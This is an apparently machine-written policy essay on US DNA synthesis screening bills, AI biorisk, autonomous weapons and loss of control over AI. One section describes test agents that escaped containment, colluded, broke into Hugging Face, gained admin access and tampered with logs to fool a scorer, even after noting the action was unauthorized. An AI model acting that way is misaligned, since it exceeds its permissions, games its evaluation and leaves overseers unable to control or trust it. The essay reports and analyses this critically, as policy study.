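Some of the newest warnings are about AI helping people get around safeguards, which requires no laboratory skill. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless companies update them, citing SecureBio's pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All three work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes DNA screening, so they are acknowledging a weakness in the remedy they favor.

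### Motive and materials

No trial can test the third premise. Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters show that people willing to mount such attacks exist, and the scarcity of similar cases suggests that they are rare. A 1989 federal act made it a crime to develop or possess biological agents for use as a weapon, punishable by up to life in prison. After the anthrax letters, the PATRIOT Act made it easier to prosecute people for possessing dangerous agents, even without explicit proof that they meant to build a weapon (Fortune, 2026). But the threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die or to escape detection.

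The argument can hold even if such people are very rare. Suppose that 30 people in a country would attempt an attack and that each had a 1% chance of success. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.4, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.3 to 0.42. Whether that increase justifies a new law depends mostly on whether a successful attack would kill five people or five million, which the trial could not measure.

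The fourth premise is weaker than it sounds, at least for beginners. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a laboratory and materials, and more than nine in ten still failed to finish the central tasks. A real attacker would also have to get the equipment and materials without attracting attention. At a House hearing in December 2025, Rep. Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, called this the "digital to physical barrier" and asked whether there were early warning signs of misuse, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025).

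Policymakers can also intervene at this barrier. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between knowing about a pathogen and having one. Screening acts on the fourth premise, so the case for it does not depend on settling the second. People who disagree about how much AI helps novices can therefore support the same bill, because a check on materials becomes more valuable if AI helps them a great deal and can still catch a trained biologist who doesn't need AI's help.

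### From an honour system to a bill

Screening predates the current concern about AI. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and by the mid-2000s private firms had developed screening software that DNA suppliers could choose to use (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

A supplier screens each order by comparing it with databases of genetic sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the material. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes that many suppliers, including his own company, follow a common protocol through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. He calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening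 costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win business from those that screen.

The federal government began with advice. The health department's guidance recommends that suppliers and customers verify who receives sequences of concern, meaning those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and keep records of the transfers. It makes similar recommendations to manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. (ASPR is the department's office for emergency preparedness.)

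Concern about AI then led the government to attach conditions to research funding. Biden's 2023 order on AI called for a screening framework to reduce the risk of people misusing advanced models, according to the forum post *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. The White House issued the framework in April 2024. Anyone who took federal funding for life-science research had to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers attested to their own compliance.

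In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. His order also required a strategy for laboratories that take no federal money, which AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explained were not covered by the framework. The August deadline passed without a replacement. At the December hearing Rep. Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, asked whether Trump's order would stop the threats under discussion and what else Congress should do. Dr. Pannu, a witness, answered that Congress could make screening mandatory nationwide.

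Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Sen. Amy Klobuchar introduced their bill on 29 January 2026. It would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to write binding rules with these main elements:

- Suppliers would have to screen orders against an official list of sequences of concern and verify that their customers are who they claim to be.
- They would be able to share order information, with privacy protections, so that someone could not avoid detection by splitting an order among several companies.
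- The government would audit suppliers and send them test orders at random intervals.
- A supplier that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000, or $500,000 if it was an individual.
- Universities and other established institutions could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks.

The bill meets all the criteria for a proposal, though parts of it read like an early draft. The enforcement section refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist, and the bill leaves the Commerce Department to set the minimum length of DNA that suppliers must screen. It describes screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a broader biosecurity strategy.

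The bill does not mention AI, although its supporters presented it as a response to AI. In *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, a statement from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco tied the bill to fears that AI makes dangerous sequences easier to design and acquire. The omission is sensible because a supplier handling a suspicious order does not need to know whether the customer used a chatbot.

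### The letter from AI executives

The open letter appeared late on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed it. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reported that dozens of scientists and security experts also signed, along with makers of synthetic DNA such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. The signatories asked Congress to act in the current session to require suppliers to screen orders and keep records that investigators could use after a suspected attack.

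Two think tanks organised the letter. One of them, the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the letter's breadth of support in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The support is broad, but several groups of signatories had something to gain. The AI executives were recommending rules whose costs would fall mainly on another industry. Suppliers that already screen would no longer have to compete with cheaper rivals that do not. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which supports the bill, notes that many leading American firms already meet the bill's standards. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the policy's risks. The letter may still be right, but these interests make the agreement less surprising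 than the signatories suggested.

On 15 September OpenAI endorsed three other biology bills, the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. It also backed a provision of the FRONTIER Act that would place independent evaluators inside leading AI companies. These endorsements did not include the Cotton–Klobuchar bill, so they are not evidence that OpenAI supports mandatory DNA screening, although Altman had signed the June letter.

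OpenAI also backed four state bills in California. One would require AI models to follow federal screening standards against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Another California bill, AB 1864, sought to make DNA suppliers screen orders and customers within the state. Gammack welcomed it but preferred a national law, because customers can easily order from outside California.

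### The November policy and the bill's status

The replacement for the 2024 framework had still not appeared in early October 2026, though a stricter standard was due to take effect on 13 October. The new standard would require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of their function, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on 2 October that the government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

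On 5 November the White House published a new national DNA screening policy, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

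| Text | Who must comply | Who checks suppliers | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health department guidance | Nobody | Suppliers themselves | None |
| 2024 framework, now replaced | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Suppliers, by attesting to their own compliance | Ineligibility for funding, with weak enforcement |
| November 2026 policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding | NIST, by testing suppliers and screening systems | Immediate loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion, possible fraud liability |
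| Cotton–Klobuchar bill | All suppliers selling to people in the United States | Government-run audits and surprise tests | Up to $750,000 |

The new policy binds laboratories that take federal money, but not privately funded companies or hobbyists. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may well screen everyone, but a supplier that serves only private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could rewrite the policy without Congress, and NIST can do its part only if it has the funding.

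Only legislation can close that gap, and Congress had not passed any by mid-November. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill, S. 3741, went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress. If the bills have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

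House members were still gathering facts that autumn. On 9 September Reps. Brian Babin and Rich McCormick, who chair the Science Committee and its oversight subcommittee, wrote to three agencies to ask which new powers they needed to protect biotechnology, according to *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (National Law Review, 2026). The letters were an inquiry, despite the word "bill" in that headline. A week later the subcommittee held a hearing, *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (House Science Committee, 2026).

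### What screening would and would not stop

Mandatory screening would work best against someone without a laboratory position who orders a known dangerous sequence and hopes nobody checks it. The official argument centres on this kind of person. Screening would also leave a record of the order, which might deter a buyer who could get past the first check.

A more capable buyer has several ways around screening. Most current systems flag sequences that resemble known threats, and Gammack warns that AI could redesign a dangerous sequence so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles one. The standard due in October was meant to address this, and the Cotton–Klobuchar bill would have NIST conduct research on software that predicts what a sequence does. Predicting function is harder than checking a list, and errors would delay legitimate research.

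Monrad and colleagues write that screening only gene-length DNA orders is no longer enough, because new techniques can assemble genes from shorter pieces. They favour screening shorter fragments and securing benchtop DNA synthesis machines, but as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing the machines. They would give screening a lower priority if it became less reliable than they had hoped.

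China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would cover those that sell to American customers, but not those that sell only outside the United States. Hopkins argues that access to the American market could still spread screening abroad, since foreign firms would have to comply to sell there. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

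Screening would not stop an attacker who did not need synthetic DNA. If the FBI was right about who sent the 2001 anthrax letters, screening would not have stopped him, because he already worked with anthrax. The screening bills also do not address the part of the official argument that concerns sarin and other chemical weapons. Governments control those partly through the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states declare certain chemicals and accept international inspections.

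### Should the rules cover materials or models?

The argument for regulating materials is that screening works whichever AI model a person used. That matters most for open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. ChinaTalk argues that China's AI industry relies more on open models and is therefore harder to govern through safeguards on the models. Screening also costs AI companies almost nothing, which makes it acceptable to politicians who worry about falling behind China.

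The case for regulating models begins with the gaps in screening. A safeguard can make a model refuse to help with a chemical weapon, or with disguising an order so that a supplier misses it. It can also take effect before the person tries to buy anything. But refusals can obstruct legitimate scientists, and people can switch to a model with weaker rules. Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the safety classifiers off, so it did not measure how much protection the classifiers give.

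Klobuchar has pursued both approaches, through the screening bill and her planned bill on testing frontier models. The Trump administration has added controls on research. Its July 2026 policy on high-risk life-science research calls for monitoring dangers from AI, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said some categories of research are too risky to pursue at all.

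Regulating materials first makes sense because screening is cheaper and the industry has nearly two decades of practice with it, but it should not replace testing models. If AI agents are already getting better at evading screening, as Monrad and colleagues fear, the security of DNA orders will depend partly on which requests the models refuse.

### Trump's pledge to verify the Biological Weapons Convention

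The rules discussed so far are aimed mostly at individuals and companies. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and although countries spent years negotiating a system of checks, the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed reckless experiments abroad for the COVID-19 pandemic and said many countries were continuing dangerous research. He saw the danger as coming from governments and their laboratories, and proposed AI as a way to control it.

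Trump said who would act and for what purpose, but not what data the system would use, who would run it or when it would start. The American biosecurity policies of July and November 2026 deal with research funding and DNA purchases, and neither sets up a way to check whether another state is complying with the convention. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill does not mention the convention.

Verification would be difficult even with better software, because the convention permits work with dangerous agents for peaceful and protective purposes, and the same laboratory may be legal or illegal depending on what its owners intend. AI could plausibly help analysts search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme. But they would still need access to the site to confirm what they found, and governments have not agreed to give it.

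ChinaTalk's more modest proposal for the planned AI talks between Washington and Beijing is that each government require its own DNA suppliers to screen orders. Outsiders could check much of this screening by placing test orders, without entering a military laboratory.

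## Two meanings of "uncontrolled": autonomous weapons and AI that exceeds its orders

Officials who call AI "uncontrolled" may mean that an armed force has deliberately let a weapon choose its targets, or that a system has done something nobody authorised, which is loss of control. An autonomous weapon may work exactly as its owner intended, but critics object to letting it choose targets at all. When AI exceeds its orders, the owner usually objects too.

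The remedies therefore differ. Governments can restrict autonomous weapons by banning some and limiting where, for how long and against whom soldiers may use the rest. To guard against loss of control, a developer needs containment (barriers that keep a system inside its intended environment), monitoring that detects an escape, and a way to shut the system down. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face in July 2026, because nobody had sent them there. A kill switch, which some bills in Congress would require, does not protect against an army that wants to keep its weapon running.

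One machine can raise both problems. For example, a commander might let a drone choose its own targets in one valley, and the drone might then exceed its orders by attacking a village in the next.

### Statements that run them together

In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, criticised the US military's use of AI. According to Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026), he said that "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" eroded ethical restraints and risked "technological runaway". He also said that the dystopia of *The Terminator*, a film in which AI-controlled robots fight humans, "could one day come true". Jiang did not explain how delegating such decisions to AI would lead to a runaway system. The Pentagon can choose whether to delegate targeting, but a runaway system would exceed its orders without anyone choosing that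 outcome. The two risks may still be connected, since a system that controls weapons could do more damage if it later exceeded its orders.

On 14 September, President Trump dismissed as a "Hoax" the idea that AI would take over the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities", Gulf News' *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons* reported. His remark rejects the most film-like version of the danger, but leaves open what he thinks of autonomous weapons that armies buy deliberately or laboratory tests that go wrong.

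Guterres tends to cover both in one speech. In Geneva in July he warned that institutions were not ready for "machines that decide", meaning AI that writes code and acts online with less and less oversight. He then called killer robots his biggest concern, according to Khaleej Times' *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026). In November he used "uncontrolled race" in a third sense, to describe a rivalry between companies and states with too few rules. The UN's institutions separate the subjects more clearly. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), while a UN scientific panel on AI published a brief on the loss of human control in September, as ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* noted.

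Campaigners also apply terms from the weapons debate to AI in general. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, says that time is running out to keep "meaningful human control" over AI, according to The National's *Bernie Sanders warns tech entrepreneurs over dangers of unregulated AI* (2026). In the weapons debate, the phrase is a standard for the use of force. It cannot mean quite the same thing for a company training a language model, because there is no attack for anyone to approve.

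Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has voiced both worries on separate occasions. In an August 2026 letter, he asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Nine months earlier he had talked about "robotic soldiers", as Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025) reported. He argued that politicians might go to war more readily if they risked losing robots instead of people. Better human control would not answer that objection, which applies even to perfectly obedient robots and to remotely piloted drones.

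### Which weapons count as autonomous

Once activated, an autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets on its own by matching what its sensors detect against a description people gave it in advance. The person who activates it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explained. The weapon does not have to look like a robot or use AI.

The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons includes those that can attack without further input, even if a person supervises them and can override them. It classes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target an operator has already chosen, separately as semi-autonomous, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

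| Case | Who or what selects the target | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot | No |
| Drone that loses its radio link during an attack | The pilot, if it continues to the target he chose; the drone, if it finds another | Only if it finds another |
| Ship's automatic gun | The gun, within settings the crew has chosen | Yes, in automatic mode, even if the crew can stop it |
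| Landmine | Whoever or whatever sets it off | Arguably, but the Pentagon's rules exclude mines |
| Decision-support list that an operator approves in seconds | Software proposes and the operator approves | Formally no |

Jamming can cut a drone's link to its pilot, which gives armies a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone. The line between a drone following its pilot's choice of target and choosing its own can be fine. If the pilot has marked a tank and the drone follows that tank for the last few hundred metres, it behaves like a homing missile. If the tank disappears into a wood and the drone attacks a lorry instead, the drone has selected a target. The two attacks would look much the same from the ground, and public information often does not establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

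A landmine fits the wording of the definition because, once activated, it attacks with no further decision by a person, though one could argue that it doesn't select a target, since it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. The Department of Defense avoids the question by excluding mines from Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so the American rules on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover an armed force that deliberately sent AI agents to break into an enemy's network.

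Decision-support systems are the hardest to fit into any definition. A person formally chooses every target, but an operator with a few seconds for each name on a list may add little to what the software has already done. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the Security Council in November that such systems could produce unlawful targeting decisions on a large scale, according to the Syrian news agency SANA's *الأمم المتحدة تدعو إلى توظيف الذكاء الاصطناعي وحظر الروبوتات القاتلة*.

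### Two standards for the human role

Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons, though the phrase has no agreed definition. The Pentagon's directive instead requires that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The table compares the two standards at three moments, using the common reading of "meaningful human control".

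| Moment | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Design | People can predict how the weapon will behave and can intervene | The weapon allows commanders and operators to exercise judgement, and passes rigorous tests in realistic conditions |
| Activation | A commander who understands the situation limits the targets, the area and the duration | Those who authorise or operate it take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement |
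| Attack | A person approves the target, or at least supervises and can stop the attack | No general requirement that a person approve each target |

The two standards differ mainly in what they require at the moment of attack. Under the Pentagon's standard, a commander could exercise all the required judgement before launching the weapon. Some supporters of meaningful human control would also accept that if the limits were tight enough, so the two sides disagree less about a ship's gun than about a drone that hunts people in a town.

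The American phrase usefully allows the right amount of judgement to vary with the weapon, but an outsider can hardly ever show that a given level was inappropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguity when it revised the directive that year. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted in its annotated copy that the phrase had been central to the American position at the United Nations and that changing it would have been very significant. Another weakness is that the clause obliges designers to make judgement possible but does not oblige commanders to use it.

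In June 2026, three advocates proposed a more exact rule in the *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. One of them was Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who spoke at the April roundtable. They asked the two armed services committees to require in the annual defence law that, at a minimum, a human operator decide to approve and engage each target, "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". They objected that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

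Their rule would apply to the list approved in seconds, because it covers any AI-enabled system involved in lethal force. It would probably not apply to an older shipboard gun that shoots down missiles, which may use no AI and does not usually aim at people. The letter does not specify how much time is enough. A fixed minimum would be easy to check but too long in some situations and too short in others.

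According to ARI, the letter followed remarks by Vice President JD Vance that humans, not machines, must make decisions over life and death. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes China's defence ministry as saying that all relevant weapons "must be put under human control". Washington, Beijing and the UN Secretary-General can thus all endorse human control while disagreeing about which weapons are under it and whether a new treaty should define it.

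### The argument for human control

The legal argument has four premises.

1. Anyone who attacks in war must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.
2. These duties belong to people and states, and somebody must be answerable if an attack breaches them.
3. A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where.
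4. Without that knowledge, the person cannot make the judgements that the law requires for the attack.

If all four premises are true, lawful attacks require enough human control for someone to make those judgements. The third premise is a matter of degree. The captain of a warship on the open sea has a good idea of what an automatic gun will fire at during the next ten minutes. An officer who releases a drone over a city for six hours knows much less, so the argument is stronger in that case.

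Guterres adds a moral argument that does not depend on what the officer knows. In November he called machines that take lives without human control "morally repugnant", and said that when civilians die the answer must never be "the algorithm did it", as Yeni Şafak reported. The first objection applies even to a machine that never makes a mistake. The second concerns responsibility, which existing law partly addresses. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted that December, affirms that international law applies to these weapons and that states must not use any that cannot comply with it. A court could still struggle to convict a commander who honestly expected the weapon to behave differently.

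#### Machines may be more precise

Unlike soldiers, machines don't get tired, frightened or angry. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same situation, requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. The General Assembly accepted part of this argument when it recognised that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances".

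This is a serious reply to the legal argument, but greater precision does not require full autonomy, because a system that is good at recognising ambulances can warn an operator who is about to hit one. Accuracy is also only part of what the law requires. Someone must make a value judgement about whether the military gain justifies the likely civilian deaths, and that person needs to know why the target matters that day. The reply does not address the moral argument, which its supporters hold regardless of the number of casualties.

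#### Defence may need machine speed

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee about a planned space-based interceptor. He hoped it could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile released decoys, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. A person who had to study the evidence and approve the shot would probably be too late.

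Speed is a convincing reason for autonomy in weapons that shoot down other weapons, and many supporters of new rules would allow it there. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. Speed is a weaker reason for autonomy in a weapon that searches for people, since there is usually time to check again. Acting quickly is risky even in defence, because an interceptor with 90 seconds to act could mistake a satellite launch for an attack.

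#### Approval can be nominal

A rule that a person must approve every strike achieves little if the person approves whatever appears on the screen. By the White House's count, US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in the opening weeks of the war with Iran. That pace alone does not prove carelessness, because many teams can work at once and some will have planned their targets months earlier. But Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans made the final decisions does not establish that they reviewed each strike carefully. Judging that would require knowing how long they took, what they could see and how often they said no.

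Opponents of strict rules can use this to argue that human control is often a fiction and not worth a treaty. Beall and his co-signatories conclude instead that the law should specify the time and information that human control requires. Their inference is better, but it has a drawback, since an army that reviews each target properly will strike fewer of them.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The clearest public case of AI exceeding its orders began during an OpenAI test in early July 2026. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well several unreleased and recent models could attack software. The models ran as agents, meaning they carried out tasks over many steps, and had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, got onto the internet and, between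 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to examine its agents, and it traced the attack to them on 20 July.

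OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had been given exercises that were impossible to solve, an unintended flaw in the test.

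According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers within hours. Their reasoning logs then show them trying to make the answers look honestly earned. Most joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. Most early accounts described a more ordinary motive. Brumfiel, in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, told radio listeners that the agents had tried to steal the answer key.

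The logs also show that agents recognised the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" but carried on, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A second agent paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, until another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites that exchange as an example of how agents could lead one another into behaviour nobody intended.

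These findings deserve a good deal of trust, with some reservations. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no fee but accepted computing credits worth roughly $400,000 for the work. OpenAI set the dates and questions and could remove confidential information. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". METR also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its decisions about the text. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own inquiry were adequate.

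### Which fears the break-in supports

The break-in is strong evidence that AI systems can do serious things their operators did not authorise, even when the limit appears in the systems' own reasoning. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". In *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*, Sen. Marsha Blackburn (2026), a Tennessee Republican, went further, writing, "Not a single human was involved." OpenAI's wording is more accurate, because people chose the exercises, reduced the safeguards and started the agents. The distinction matters for Sen. Josh Hawley's proposal that developers should face the same product-liability rules as other manufacturers, because liability must be based on a human decision or a company's product.

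The episode was mainly a failure of containment and monitoring, and is only weak evidence for the fear of a machine that nobody can switch off. For about a week OpenAI did not try to stop the agents, because it did not know there was anything to stop. It began shutting down the test runs on 19 July, the day of the alert. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An internal team had seen unauthorised communication and internet use in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such warning signs.

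The agents showed little sign of hostility to people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they tampered with records of their own actions, but that the tampering was aimed at the scorer and they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But an attack on a hospital's computers could kill patients whatever the attacker's motive. The agents also did little to involve a human. The newsletter Platformer reported that the investigators' search found between three and six cases in which an agent even considered raising the alarm.

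In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders warned of a much larger danger, that humanity might not survive if people lost control of advanced AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. The break-in cannot establish that danger. The agents got in one another's way, gained nothing on the test and had no means of acting outside computers. The case for extinction also assumes that future systems will be far more capable, that developers will fail to contain them and that they could do lasting physical harm. The break-in is mainly relevant to the second assumption.

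Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks developers will learn to contain their systems. He offered to bet that each of the companies' recent incidents was "within their control in the future to prevent it". The missed warnings support him, since closer attention in May might have prevented the July incident. However, Anthropic also disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests, so the problem was not confined to one careless company. At a Senate hearing on "Rogue AI" on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, warned that agents now work so fast and in such numbers that detailed human supervision is often impossible. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that companies use other AI systems to watch the agents. Huang's bet therefore depends on how reliable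 those monitoring systems are.

Speed creates the same difficulty for a missile interceptor, but a developer can slow its agents down or pause a test without losing a battle. Strict containment is therefore easier to demand of a laboratory than of an air-defence unit under attack.

### The opposite worry: a model that refuses

At the April roundtable, Rep. John McGuire worried that AI might refuse to take lethal action on "moral" grounds, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). If the order were lawful, the software would be overriding a person with the authority to give it. That would also be a failure of human control, though not what people usually mean by a rogue weapon.

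How much a model's refusal matters depends on what the model is used for. An officer can draft a strike plan himself if a chatbot declines to help, but a ship's crew may die if its defences depend on a model that refuses to fire at an incoming missile. A military can guard against this by testing models on lawful but unpleasant tasks before relying on them, and by keeping a way to operate without them.

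McGuire spoke a few weeks after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which would not let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about a company's terms of use, which officials knew and could argue about, and they could also find another supplier. But a refusal by the model itself could come without warning in the middle of an operation, and the operators might not understand why.

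Some refusals are desirable. American service members must disobey clearly unlawful orders, and a system that carried out every instruction would remove one check on illegal attacks. Developers also train models to decline certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon. At Hugging Face, the agents that recorded in their logs that the attack was unauthorised should have stopped. McGuire wants a model that carries out a commander's lawful orders. A model could in principle do both, but it would have to recognise who is entitled to give an order and whether the order is lawful, which military lawyers sometimes find difficult.

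## Where governments draw the line between military and civilian AI

Most of the new laws on AI exclude defence, so military lawyers judging an AI-assisted strike work mainly from the law of war. The wording of the exclusions varies, and it determines which rules apply when a company sells the same model to a hospital, a police force and an army.

### How the exclusions work

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed exclusion. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a private contractor that runs a targeting system for an army. An army hospital that uses AI to read X-rays has a weaker claim to the exemption, because reading X-rays is probably not an exclusively military purpose.

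According to the Act's preamble, a product sold for both military and civilian purposes stays within the Act. If an army lends the police a system built for the battlefield, the Act begins to apply, and the police must make sure the system complies. But an army may use a dual-purpose product in war without following the Act. The developer of a general-purpose model therefore keeps its civilian duties even if an army is its biggest customer, but nobody has duties under the Act for what the army does with the model.

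The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 entirely excludes "matters relating to national defence", a phrase the drafters took from the organisation's 1949 founding statute. For national security, a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights. A government could therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services.

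California's SB 53 takes a third approach, basing its exclusion on who is acting. It excludes lawful federal activity, whether by a civilian agency or the army.

### Two tracks at the United Nations

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, a US-led proposal, by consensus. The resolution calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and covers only systems "in the non-military domain". In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel can therefore study an AI agent that escapes from a company's test, as it did in its September brief on loss of control, but not an army's drone that ignores a recall order.

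The civilian track has been contentious even though it excludes military matters. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft supporting the panel and the dialogue by 79 votes to 57. The United States and the European Union objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that the draft expressly excludes military uses and warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI.

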